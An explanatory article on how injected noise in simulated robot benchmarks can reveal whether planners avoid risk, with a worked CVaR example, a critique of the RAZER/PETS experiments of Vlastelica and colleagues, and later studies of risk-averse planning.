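# Injected noise as a test of whether simulated robot planners avoid risk

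## Why noise is added to simulated robot tests

In a simulated robot test, a controller drives a model of a robot through a task in a physics simulator, and the result is scored. Experimenters can inject noise by adding random disturbances from a stated distribution, such as pushes on the torso, errors in motor commands or small jumps in the robot's position. One reason to do this is to find out whether the controller avoids situations where a small mishap would cause a fall, a dropped object or a collision. Many standard simulated tasks cannot show this without noise because they are deterministic. The same actions from the same starting state always produce the same motion, so a robot that passes a centimetre from a ledge gets past it every time.

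### What the simulator computes and what the benchmark scores

Many robotics researchers use the physics engine MuJoCo. The *Simulation* chapter of its documentation describes the inputs to each step, which include the state, chiefly the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and the control, which is the signal to its motors. The user can also apply forces directly to any body. The engine uses the positions to work out where every part of the robot is and which surfaces touch. It then computes the forces, including those from springs and dampers, gravity, the motors, and the contacts that keep a foot from sinking into the floor. It calculates the acceleration from these forces and uses it to move the state forward by one timestep, often two thousandths of a second.

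Simulation steps in MuJoCo are not random. According to its documentation, a user who saves a state, reloads it and repeats the step in the same software version gets an identical next state. Isaac Lab, another robot simulator, also gives identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and version, according to its *Reproducibility and Determinism* page, but does not guarantee them for cloth or soft objects.

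A benchmark adds a task and a score. In Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a common locomotion task, a one-legged figure has to hop forward for up to 1,000 control steps, or eight simulated seconds. At each step it earns one point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large motor torques. "Upright" mainly means that the torso is higher than 0.7 metres and tilted by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The run ends when the torso goes outside those limits. A hopper that leans at 10 degrees therefore earns the same point for being upright as one that stands straight. Falling has no separate penalty. The robot only loses what it would have earned in the remaining steps, so a fall near the end of the run barely lowers the score.

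Manipulation benchmarks can also leave danger out of their scoring. In Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper must move a block to a target on or above a table. By default, the score at each of the 50 steps depends only on whether the block is within 5 centimetres of the target. An alternative version uses the distance itself. Neither version has a term for the route or for how often the gripper lost the block.

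Without noise, a simulated robot that travels along a ledge without falling gets full marks. It usually scores slightly higher than a more careful robot, because the path along the edge is often shorter. With a small amount of noise, the robot near the edge sometimes falls. Suppose that random disturbances shift the robot sideways, at the point where it passes closest to the edge, by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A robot whose planned path runs 1 centimetre from the edge falls in about one run in six, while one whose path runs 3 centimetres from the edge falls in roughly one run in 740.

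Both Farama tasks are random only at the start. The hopper begins with tiny random errors in its position and velocity, and the block and its target appear in random places. The starting errors can affect the outcome because, as MuJoCo's documentation warns, contact between bodies magnifies small differences. A hopper with a poor gait may fall from one start and stay upright from another. However, the experimenter cannot control where along the course these differences take effect or how large the effect is.

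*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) modifies the Hopper and Walker tasks because the originals are deterministic, and risk-sensitive choice requires uncertainty. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) similarly notes that the starting state is the only source of randomness in MuJoCo tasks. Both papers add noise to the score, which doesn't change how the robot's body moves. This is enough to study choice under uncertainty in the abstract, but a test that counts falls and drops needs noise that affects the motion.

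### Planners and policies

A planner is a controller that uses a model to predict the results of candidate action sequences and picks one. The usual way to build one is model predictive control, which engineers devised in the late 1960s and have since applied to chemical plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, as Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, recount. In outline it is a loop:

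1. Measure the robot's current state and play out a number of candidate action sequences from that state in the model, over a short stretch of future time known as the horizon.
2. Add up the cost of each predicted run, or rollout, and compare the totals.
3. Send the first action of the best sequence to the robot.
4. Measure the new state and start again, with the old plan as the first guess.

Planners differ mainly in how they search for the best sequence of actions. Some compute derivatives, which measure how the cost would change with a slight change in each action. Others try many random variations of the current plan. *Robust and Efficient MuJoCo-based Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents the two procedures side by side, and both end by sending the first command to the robot. Some planners carry out several actions before replanning, as in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human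 Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), which uses a model learned from data.

The loop can run fast enough for a real machine. Devaraj, Xie and Correll (2026), in *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects*, used it to make a humanoid robot brace one arm on a table and reach far across it with the other. Their planner tried 20 candidate sequences at a time, looked one second ahead and replanned about 34 times a second on a laptop. The robot therefore carried out about 30 milliseconds of each one-second plan before a new one replaced it.

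Injected noise disturbs the simulated robot itself, whatever plan the planner has chosen. Some planners add noise to their own candidate plans to search by random variation, and papers often describe this with the same words and symbols as a disturbance. This search noise does not endanger the robot, because the robot carries out only the plan that the search produces.

A policy, by contrast, is a trained rule that maps the robot's observations directly to actions. Nearly all of its computation happens during training, which Howell and colleagues describe as powerful and general but slow and data-intensive. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues add in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) that most policies serve one task, while a model can be used for any task for which someone can write a cost function.

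An experimenter can add noise to a planner's model, then remove it, and see how the chosen path changes without any retraining. With a policy, any caution is already part of the trained rule, so finding out where it came from takes another round of training. A planner with a noise-free model would stay close to a ledge because each candidate action sequence has exactly one outcome in that model. The path along the edge ends safely there, so keeping farther away has no benefit unless someone has written a safety margin into the cost function.

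### Recovery and avoidance

Noise can test two different abilities. The first is recovery, which means regaining balance after a push makes the robot stumble. The second is avoidance, which means choosing a course on which pushes do little harm. A robot that recovers well can take a narrow ledge that a less stable robot would need to avoid.

Recovering from disturbances is easy to confuse with avoiding risk in a robot that runs model predictive control, because replanning provides a good deal of recovery by itself. Each plan starts from the robot's measured state, so if a gust moves the robot, the next plan starts from its new position even if the model doesn't include wind. For example, the planner for Devaraj and colleagues' humanoid used a deterministic model, yet the hardware reached the commanded target in 48 of 54 trials despite imperfect sensing and friction. This is good evidence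 of control under imperfect conditions, but the experiment didn't test whether the planner would choose a safer reach over a riskier one, because it offered no such choice. A low number of falls under noise is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a planner avoids risk.

A test of risk avoidance needs at least two ways of doing the task that differ in how much harm a disturbance does. For example, a robot arm can move a box across a table by lifting it, which is quick, but the arm drops the box if its grip slips. It can also slide the box, in which case a slip causes only a short delay. Without noise, lifting is better. With enough noise on the grip, a risk-averse planner should slide the box, as it did in an experiment by Vlastelica and colleagues.

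Some researchers have completely separated avoiding risk from recovering from disturbances. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) adds random amounts to the score only while the simulated robot is in one part of its track, and reports how often each trained policy enters that part. The noise doesn't affect the robot's body, so the robot has nothing to recover from. The random amounts also average zero, so a policy that only maximizes its average score has no reason to avoid that part. If a policy does avoid it, aversion to the spread of outcomes is a natural explanation. The drawback of this design is that the noise causes no physical failures.

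At the other extreme, the wind blows everywhere, so the robot has no calm part of the track to retreat to. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies a randomly varying horizontal force at every step to the Hopper and to Walker2D, a two-legged relative. It uses these two robots because they can fall over. A robot can still be cautious by moving more slowly or holding a steadier posture, but this is hard to tell apart from skill at catching a stumble.

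### Uncertainty, risk and how to put numbers on them

Vlastelica and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a planner may face. Aleatoric uncertainty is part of the system and remains however much data is collected; their example is the noise in a robot's sensors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. A planner with a thousand hours of data from a gusty bridge may model the distribution of gusts very well and still be unable to predict the next one.

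Injected noise is meant to be aleatoric, or irreducibly random. The computer actually generates it from a starting number, called the seed, so an experimenter who reuses the seed can replay a noisy run exactly. But a planner without access to the seed cannot predict the noise.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same behaviour. A planner with a learned model may avoid a bridge because the bridge is windy, or because it has little data about bridges and its model overstates the danger. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that too little data can also lead a planner into unsafe places where it underestimates the uncertainty. When the planner's model is an exact copy of the simulator, including the noise, there is no epistemic uncertainty about the physics, so the test result is easier to interpret.

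How a planner handles uncertainty depends on whether it is risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-neutral planner considers only the average outcome, while a risk-averse one accepts a somewhat worse average outcome to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. Risk neutrality is the default setting in the planning software of Howell and colleagues. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) describe it as the standard formulation for trained agents too, but they object that an average can neglect rare and possibly catastrophic events.

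A small example shows how. Suppose that the robot on the ledge path completes ten noisy runs with these returns, a return being the total score of one run:

100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 40, 20

In ten runs with noise, a simulated robot on a path along a ledge scores 100 in the first eight, then falls in the last two and scores 40 and 20. Its mean score is 860 / 10 = 86, and the mean of its worst two runs is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. A longer path, well away from the edge, scores 80 in every run, so both means are 80. Without noise, the benchmark would have favoured the ledge by 100 to 80. Noise reveals the falls, but the overall mean still favours the ledge by 86 to 80. Ranking the longer path first requires a measure that focuses on the bad runs, such as the mean of the worst two.

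The mean of the worst two in ten is an instance of conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of runs, in this case the worst 20%. The fraction is a choice. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* works with the worst 20%, in combination with the mean, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* with the worst 10%, which in the example would leave a single run with a return of 20. For a random return Z and a worst fraction β, the general definition that Lee and colleagues use comes to

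CVaR(Z) = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (1/β) × E[max(t − Z, 0)]

where E stands for the average. The term inside the brackets is the amount by which a run falls short of the threshold. With β = 0.2 and t = 40, only the run that scored 20 falls short, by 20 points; the average shortfall over ten runs is 2, division by 0.2 makes it 10, and 40 − 10 gives 30 again. No other threshold gives more.

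A chance constraint instead requires that the probability of a forbidden event stay below a stated limit. Vlastelica and colleagues use one in their planner to limit the predicted probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. The ledge path led to falls in two of ten runs, an estimated probability of 20%, so a limit of 5% would rule it out however well the other eight runs went. The constraint depends only on how often the robot falls, not on how bad the falls are. CVaR does depend on severity, but only as far as the score reflects it. In the Hopper task, where a fall in the last few steps barely lowers the score, a robot could fall at the end of every run and still have a fairly good CVaR.

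## Four early tests: a windy bridge, a fast runner, a dropped box and a leaning robot

The robot arm that slid a box instead of lifting it comes from a set of four simulated tests. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2022) described the tests in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, published in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning, and reissued the paper a year later as *Mind the Uncertainty*. The tests are an early example of injecting noise to find out whether a planner avoids risk. Their designs are still useful, but the success rates come from planners that are several years old and are no guide to how current ones perform.

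All four tests run in MuJoCo. In each one, noise makes the most direct way of doing the task dangerous, and the robot has a safer alternative that is somewhat slower or less accurate.

| Test | Task | Hazard | Safer alternative | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeMaze | Cross lava by one of three bridges | Gusts push the robot off the shortest bridge | Take a longer bridge | Learned from data |
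| Noisy-HalfCheetah | Run forward | Random disturbances above a certain speed | Run more slowly | Learned from data |
| Noisy-FetchPickAndPlace | Carry a box across a table | The grip slips and the box falls | Slide the box | Noisy copy of the simulator |
| Solo8-LeanOverObject | Lean towards a target | The robot loses its balance and enters the space around a fragile object | Keep farther from the object | Noisy copy of the simulator |

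### The two planners

Vlastelica and colleagues compared two planners that use the same random search method, which keeps the best few action sequences and draws new ones close to those. On the bridges, for example, each planner ran three rounds of this search before every move, trying 128 sequences of 30 steps and keeping the best ten in each round.

The two planners rank the sequences differently. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages each sequence's cost over several random predictions. RAZER also adds a penalty that grows with the random spread in the predicted motion. The experimenter sets the penalty's weight. RAZER can also apply a chance constraint.

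According to the paper's main text, after the search the robot carries out the first action of the average of the best sequences, but according to the pseudocode and the table of settings, it carries out the first action of the single best sequence. Anyone repeating the tests has to choose between the two, and the choice could matter when there is noise. A sequence may rank first because its random predictions were lucky, and averaging ten good sequences reduces the effect of that luck.

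### Three bridges and a side wind

In BridgeMaze, a cube has to cross from a platform on the left to one on the right, using one of three bridges. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong gusts blow across it. The lower bridge is longer and has no walls, so a poorly controlled cube can fall off even without wind. The upper bridge is the longest and has walls.

The wind is noise in the force on the cube. Every five simulation steps, the program draws a new sideways force with a random direction and a strength between zero and a set maximum. The force acts only in a rectangle around the middle of the map.

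Vlastelica and colleagues tuned the wind so that the cube had some chance of getting across, but they do not report the maximum force or how many simulation steps pass between the planner's decisions. If the planner decides at every simulation step, each gust lasts for five decisions. The learned model treats the noise at each step as independent, so it would underestimate how far a lasting gust carries the cube. This problem disappears if the planner decides only every five steps. Two people could therefore follow the published description and build tests of quite different difficulty.

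The planner that averages cost reached the goal in 29 of 50 runs (58%). The planner that also penalises unpredictability reached it in 48 (96%) with the best of several penalty weights. Chance differences in the wind are unlikely to explain so large a gap, though reporting only the best weight slightly overstates how well the method works. With very large weights, the planner became so cautious that the cube moved only slowly, and results got worse again.

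This is a good comparison because both planners used the same learned model, so neither had better data. The model came from a training run that had covered the whole map. However, all the runs relied on that one model, so they show how much the results vary with the wind but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained.

The success rate also does not show which bridge the cube took, so some of the improvement could have come from crossing the windy bridge more skilfully rather than avoiding it. And it groups different kinds of failure together. The training runs lasted 80 steps, and if the test runs had a similar limit, a cube that ran out of time on a safe bridge counted the same as one that fell into the lava. A repeat of the test should record which bridge the cube takes and count falls separately.

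A lack of data can easily look like caution, as an earlier stage of the experiment shows. To collect data, Vlastelica and colleagues gave RAZER a bonus for visiting places where its five neural networks disagreed, a sign that the model has too little data there. The bonus had to exclude the wind's randomness, which more data could not reduce. Otherwise, it would have kept the cube at the windy bridge.

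PETS had no such bonus. It found the lower bridge, kept using it and did not explore the rest of the map. It avoided the windy bridge at that stage only because it had learned so little about the alternatives. With the model trained on data from the whole map, it sometimes tried the windy bridge and usually failed. An experimenter who tested it only with the first model could have concluded that it was careful.

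The printed reward formula also seems to contain a mistake. At each step, the cube is rewarded for its progress towards the goal, but gets −1 instead if a certain coordinate drops below −1.5. A fall should show up in the cube's height, but the appendix uses this coordinate elsewhere for the direction of the wind, which is sideways. Read literally, the formula would penalise a cube for being too far to one side, even on solid ground, and would ignore falls on the other side. Vlastelica and colleagues probably meant the height, and anyone rebuilding the test should use that.

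### A runner that becomes unsteady at speed

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated task in which a two-legged figure runs forward as fast as it can. In the noisy version, random disturbances begin only when its forward velocity exceeds 6, so a planner can avoid the risk by running more slowly rather than by choosing a different route.

Here the planners learned their models from scratch. They collected one 300-step run per training round, or 45,000 steps after 150 rounds. PETS, which averages cost, accelerated, lost its stability and ended up slower than the planner that also penalises unpredictability. Vlastelica and colleagues explain that PETS detects a danger only if one of its random predictions includes a failure, so it mostly ignored the noise.

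This explanation weakens the result as evidence of risk aversion. Risk aversion should reduce average performance somewhat, but in this test the penalty raised the average speed. PETS did worse even on average performance, which it is designed to maximize, apparently because it estimated the average badly. If it had used more random predictions for each action sequence, it might also have slowed down, without any aversion to risk. The penalty helped the robot, but it may have done so by making up for poor predictions.

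It is also unclear how much noise the robots encountered. In the chart from the 2023 workshop version by Vlastelica and colleagues, the scale for average velocity ends below 6, the speed at which the noise starts, so the robots must have spent part of each run, and perhaps most of it, below that speed. The paper does not report the share of time they spent above it, which would most directly show whether a planner avoided the noise.

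A more serious problem for anyone repeating this test is that the paper describes the noise in two incompatible ways. In the main text, Vlastelica and colleagues add it to the robot's actions, but in the appendix they add it to the simulator's state, with a variance of 0.2 for each component.

Action noise changes the commands to the motors, and the weight of the limbs smooths out some of the effect, whereas state noise moves the body directly. A variance of 0.2 means a standard deviation of about 0.45, which for a joint angle in radians is about 26 degrees. A leg could jump by that much in a single time step, possibly into the floor.

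The two versions also differ in how hard the noise is to learn. Vlastelica and colleagues write in the main text that the action noise makes control very challenging because it becomes a complicated, non-Gaussian disturbance of the robot's state. Gaussian noise added directly to the state stays Gaussian, and each of their neural networks predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution, so state noise would suit their model unusually well. If a repeat with action noise found a smaller benefit from the penalty, nobody could tell from the paper whether that contradicted the original result.

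### A box that slips

In the third test, a robot arm with seven joints must move a box from one side of a table to the other. Lifting the box is the shortest way, but noise in the gripper command can make the arm drop it. The noise stops shortly before the target, so the arm can slide the box most of the way and lift it only at the end.

The planner that also penalises unpredictability did this, and it dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. Vlastelica and colleagues plot the planner that averages cost in the same chart but give no figure for it in the text. They describe the sliding but do not report how many runs included it.

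This test has an advantage over the bridges. In BridgeMaze, the wind blows only where it can do harm, so a planner that avoided all noise would look the same as one that avoided danger. That is a concern with RAZER because its penalty depends on how unpredictable the motion is, not on how much damage could follow. Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is debatable and defend it by assuming that unpredictable situations are hard to control.

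The arm cannot avoid the noise on the table, whether it lifts the box or slides it, so it has to move in a way that makes a loose grip less harmful. Sliding is therefore better evidence of avoiding a hazard than a detour around the wind would be. But Vlastelica and colleagues note that the penalty also made the planner waste fewer of its trial sequences on highly unpredictable motions, so some of the improvement may come from a more efficient search.

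The paper is inconsistent about where the noise stops. In the main text, the noise applies wherever the x-coordinate is below 0.8. In the appendix, it applies until the y-coordinate reaches 1.67, with the box starting at −1.5 and the target at 2.0. By the appendix's numbers, the gripper is noisy for 3.17 units of the 3.5-unit journey, and only about the last 9% is safe for lifting. The same calculation isn't possible for the main text, which gives no start or target. The boundary determines how far the arm has to slide the box and how much room it has to lift it, so a replication with a different boundary could get a very different rate of drops.

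The results contain a similar mismatch. Vlastelica and colleagues introduce the chart as showing how drops depend on the penalty, but it keeps the penalty fixed and varies the noise over five levels, from 0.1 to 5.0. It therefore shows how well one penalty setting performs under stronger noise, and can't be used to choose a penalty.

The paper also does not specify whether the noise levels are standard deviations or variances. If the highest level, 5.0, is a variance, the standard deviation is only about 2.2. The paper does not give the average of the noise either, which matters because positive values open the gripper. Noise with a positive average would add a constant bias toward opening, on top of the random variation.

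### Forbidden zones: a fragile object and a low ceiling

In the fourth test, Solo8, a small four-legged robot, starts lying down and must stand up and lean forward until the front and rear of its trunk reach two target points. A box-shaped zone near its path represents a fragile object that it must not touch. A soft constraint in the simulator holds its front feet to the ground to stop it from jumping around.

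Noise on the robot's eight joint commands can make it lose its balance. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.3, so its standard deviation is about 0.55. It is equally strong in every posture and at every moment, so the robot cannot escape it by moving elsewhere and can only leave more room between itself and the object.

For this test, Vlastelica and colleagues used RAZER's limit on the predicted probability of entering the forbidden zone. With the limit, the robot almost always stayed out of the zone, unlike with the planner that averages cost, but it followed its targets less accurately. A risk-averse planner should trade some accuracy for safety, although Vlastelica and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the planner's fixed search budget, which now had to serve two goals. They do not report the number of runs.

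They also gave HalfCheetah a virtual ceiling at a height of 0.3. The runner received a large penalty whenever its body rose above the ceiling, but the run continued. Both planners had this penalty in their costs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. RAZER again produced far fewer violations. The paper does not specify whether violations are counted at every step. If they are, a single long leap may count as many violations.

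The uncertainty about where the HalfCheetah noise enters also affects how to interpret ceiling violations. If the noise is added to the simulator's state, it changes the body's height with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is more than the height of the ceiling. One random draw could then lift the runner through the ceiling whatever the planner had chosen, so some violations would have nothing to do with caution. If the noise is added to the actions, the body has to leave the ground by its own motion, which the planner has more control over.

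Vlastelica and colleagues call the limit δ. Their formula adds a fixed penalty for each predicted step at which the probability of a violation is greater than δ, so a higher δ is more permissive. At δ = 0.05, the penalty applies when the predicted probability exceeds 5%, and at δ = 1 it never applies, because no probability is greater than 1.

However, Vlastelica and colleagues write in the caption to the ceiling results that violations become rare as δ increases, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. The formula is probably right and the caption wrong, because in both charts they place the planner that averages cost, which had far more violations, at δ = 1. That placement makes sense only if a high δ means little or no protection. The caption would be correct if δ were the required probability of staying safe, but then δ = 1 would be the strictest setting.

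Mistaking which setting is safer could reverse the purpose of the test. In the leaning experiment, the limit was set to either 0.01 or 0.95. Someone who followed the caption would choose 0.95 as the safer setting. Under the formula, however, that planner would be penalized only when the risk of hitting the fragile object at a given step exceeded 95%.

### Exact models and no hardware

In the box and leaning-robot tests, Vlastelica and colleagues gave the planners copies of the true simulator with the same noise built in, so the planners did not have to learn how the noise worked. Each copy drew its own random numbers, which meant the planners had the correct odds of every disturbance but could not predict the next one. The researchers used an exact model for the box partly because the task was difficult and partly to make the role of the noise easier to study.

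The box and the leaning robot are therefore cleaner but less realistic tests of what a planner does with a known risk. The arm's planner had exact information about where the noise ended, which no robot in a warehouse would have. The bridges and the runner are closer to practice in this respect, but their results depend on both the planner's attitude to risk and the quality of what it learned.

None of the four tests used a physical robot. In the workshop version, Vlastelica and colleagues say they had planned experiments with a real Solo8, but the pandemic restricted access to their laboratory for a year and a half. They describe the work as an important step towards safe learning on real hardware on their project page, *Reinforcement Learning and Control*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. They chose the noise on Solo8's joints to imitate real disturbances, but report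 no measurements from a real robot to support its size or shape.

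## Choosing a task in which caution can show

Injected noise can reveal caution only in a task with four features:

1. The robot can succeed in at least two ways.
2. Noise causes failure more often in one of them than in the other.
3. The safer way has a price, such as lost time or accuracy.
4. The robot cannot undo a failure within the run.

BridgeMaze, which has a short windy bridge and longer alternatives, is one example. A simpler example has two routes to a goal. The safe route always returns 6. The short route returns 10 if the robot gets through and −10 if it falls, which happens with probability q.

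The test needs all four features. Without the safe route, every planner would have to take the short one. If the robot were just as likely to fall on the safe route, with the same return of −10, the short route would never be the worse choice. If the safe route also returned 10, any planner that accounted for the noise would take it, whether or not it was risk-averse. And if a fallen robot could climb back up and still finish with a return of 7, the short route would be better even if the robot fell every time. This problem is common with robot arms. A box dropped on the table is often still within reach, so dropping it wastes only a little time, but a box that rolls off the table is gone for the rest of the run.

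### The range of noise that separates two planners

The average return of the short route is

10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q

This is greater than 6 as long as q is below 20%, so a risk-neutral planner takes the short route up to that point.

A planner that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% gives up the short route much sooner. If q is 1%, then 1,000 runs contain about 10 falls, and the worst 100 runs are those 10 falls and 90 successes. Their average is (10 × −10 + 90 × 10) / 100 = 8. For any q up to 10%, the same calculation gives

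[q × (−10) + (0.1 − q) × 10] / 0.1 = 10 − 200q

CVaR exceeds 6 only while q is below 2%. Once q reaches 10%, the worst tenth consists entirely of falls and CVaR stays at −10.

| Failure probability q | Average return of short route | CVaR of short route (worst 10%) | Risk-neutral planner takes | CVaR planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Short route | Short route |
| 1% | 9.8 | 8 | Short route | Short route |
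| 5% | 9 | 0 | Short route | Safe route |
| 15% | 7 | −10 | Short route | Safe route |
| 25% | 5 | −10 | Safe route | Safe route |

The two planners can be distinguished only when the noise puts q between 2% and 20%. An experimenter who tried only q = 1% could conclude that the CVaR planner was not risk-averse, and one who tried only q = 25% could conclude that the risk-neutral planner was risk-averse.

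Other returns give different thresholds but the same ratio between them. The risk-neutral threshold is the return given up by taking the safe route (here 10 − 6 = 4) divided by the return lost in a fall (here 10 − (−10) = 20). A planner that maximises CVaR over the worst fraction β switches at β times that threshold. The useful range of q therefore always spans a factor of ten when β is 10%, but only a factor of two when β is 50% (from 10% to 20% in this example), so mild risk aversion is harder to detect.

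Falls also have to be rare on the safe route. If the robot fell in 15% of runs on the safe route and 30% on the short one, and every fall had a return of −10, the worst tenth of runs on either route would all be falls. The CVaR planner would then rate the two routes equally.

The failure probability also depends on how well each planner recovers from disturbances, so two planners with the same attitude to risk may choose different routes. An experimenter can estimate this probability for each planner by closing the safe route, sending the planner down the short one many times and counting the falls.

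### Tasks in which noise changes nothing

For a risk-neutral planner, there is a large class of tasks in which noise makes no difference to the best course of action. Take a robot at a distance x from the centre of a path. It makes a correction u, and then a random push w, with mean zero and variance σ², moves it to x + u + w. The cost is the square of the correction plus the square of the new distance. On average this comes to

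u² + E[(x + u + w)²] = u² + (x + u)² + σ²

The noise adds σ² to the expected cost whatever the robot does. The best correction is u = −x/2, halfway back to the centre, with or without noise. Over longer runs the best fraction changes, but it still does not depend on the noise. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) shows that the noise only adds a constant to the expected future cost at each step.

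Engineers call this property certainty equivalence, because the best controller acts as if the noise were certain to equal its average. It holds when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is added to the state. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains that if the noise also averages zero, the rest of its distribution is irrelevant. In such a task, a push adds the same average cost at the centre of the path as far from it, so the robot has no safer place to go. A robot that makes small corrections around a standing posture and is scored on squared errors can come close to this case.

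A controller that gives extra weight to expensive runs behaves differently even here. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied controllers that minimise the average of an exponential of the quadratic cost. He found that the best controller is still linear, but that it depends on the covariance of the noise, so certainty equivalence fails. In the path example, a controller that minimises E[exp(θ × cost)] should make the correction

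u = −x / (2 − 2θσ²)

where θ sets the strength of the risk aversion. With no noise this is again −x/2. With θ = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the robot corrects two thirds of the distance instead of half. If the variance doubles to 2, the average of the exponential becomes infinite for every possible correction, and the controller can no longer rank them. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general condition for this breakdown.

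Testing at a single noise level would not identify this kind of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral controller also corrects two thirds of the distance if its designer halves the weight on effort. The experimenter would have to vary the noise and check whether the correction changes. It should not change for a risk-neutral controller. Even then, a count of falls might not show the difference, which would be in how firmly the robot steers.

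Cliffs, contacts and noise that varies with the state all break certainty equivalence. The cost jumps at a cliff's edge, so a push that is harmless in one place is disastrous a few centimetres away. Contacts change the dynamics abruptly, for example when a foot lands or a grip slips. Noise that varies with the state or the command lets the robot reduce its exposure. Suppose the random push in the path example is proportional to the correction u, with variance s²u². This variance adds to the average cost, and the best correction becomes −x / (2 + s²). With s² = 1, the robot should move only a third of the way back.

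*Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the general version of this formula, and *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a controller designed without regard to such noise can make the system unstable. Both papers concern controllers that minimise average cost. So in a task with cliffs, contacts or varying noise, a planner that changes course when the noise is on is taking the noise into account, but it may still be risk-neutral.

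### The price of failure

The return for a fall influences the result as much as the noise does. If a fall on the short route returns −190 instead of −10, the average becomes 10 − 200q, the same formula that the CVaR planner used before. The risk-neutral planner now abandons the short route at q = 2%. With only these two routes and q below 10%, its choices are identical to those of a CVaR planner with the original penalty.

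A very large penalty reduces the test to checking whether the planner accounts for the noise at all. With a very small penalty, even a strongly risk-averse planner has little reason to avoid some failures, such as a fall near the end of a Hopper run. Planners being compared need the same penalty, and reporting the risk-neutral threshold with the results lets readers judge the penalty's effect.

One way to limit the problem is to give the dangerous option the higher average return. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, using a small maze where each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The shortest path crosses a cell that adds a random number of points, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. An 11-step detour has a slightly lower average return but no randomness.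 A trained policy that reliably takes the detour therefore gives up some average return, and Luo and colleagues recorded how often each policy took it.

They also added noisy regions to HalfCheetah and to Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but changed the reward in both tasks so that running forward and running backward were rewarded equally. This makes the test weaker, because a robot can avoid the noise without giving up reward. Even a risk-neutral policy may run away from the noise by chance. They left out other MuJoCo robots because one direction was inherently harder than the other, so a robot could end up on the calm side simply because it was easier to reach.

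### Danger zones that average zero

In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) used a danger zone that a planner cannot detect from averages alone. The robot does not know its exact state (partial observation), so each planner keeps 200 weighted guesses about it. An ordinary planner rates the immediate cost of an action by its average over these guesses. Their version uses the average over the worst 10% of them and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

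In the task ContinuousLaserTag, the robot chases a target for up to 50 steps in an area with two danger zones. The reward in a zone is +10 with probability 90% and −90 with probability 10%, so the average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, while the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is −90. A planner that maximizes average reward therefore has no incentive to avoid the zones, and if it does avoid them, it must be for some reason other than the danger.

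Pariente and Indelman modified two existing planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran 500 episodes of each version with up to four seconds of planning per step. The original POMCPOW spent an average of 4.03 steps per run in the danger zones, and the cautious version spent 0.04. For PFT-DPW the figures were 2.38 and 0.14. Every version reached the goal in every run. The study also had three other tasks, with these results for POMCPOW:

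| Task | Average reward from the hazard | Dangerous events per run, original and cautious | Average return, original and cautious | Runs that reached the goal, original and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContinuousLaserTag | 0 | 4.03 and 0.04 | −1.0 and −4.3 | 100% and 100% |
| LightDark | −40 | 2.28 and 0.45 | −104.1 and −23.3 | 100% and 100% |
| PushPOMDP | −5 | 2.79 and 1.66 | −12.2 and −13.9 | 64% and 33% |
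| PacMan | −20 | 0.90 and 0.57 | −9.6 and −14.5 | No fixed goal |

In PacMan, the cautious version of the planner had fewer collisions and a lower average return, which is the trade-off that risk aversion should produce. In LightDark, a navigation task with obstacles, the cautious version had fewer collisions but also a much better average return. The original planner was trying to maximise that average, so its collisions reflect poor planning more than indifference to risk.

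In PushPOMDP, the robot has to push an object to a goal along a route that passes close to an obstacle, and it has no good second way to succeed. Pariente and Indelman explain that the cautious planner makes a detour or abandons the push. Some of the reduction in collisions therefore comes from giving up. But the task leaves some room for caution. Another risk-averse version of POMCPOW, which applies CVaR to the robot's possible future beliefs, had 2.18 collisions per run and reached the goal 71% of the time.

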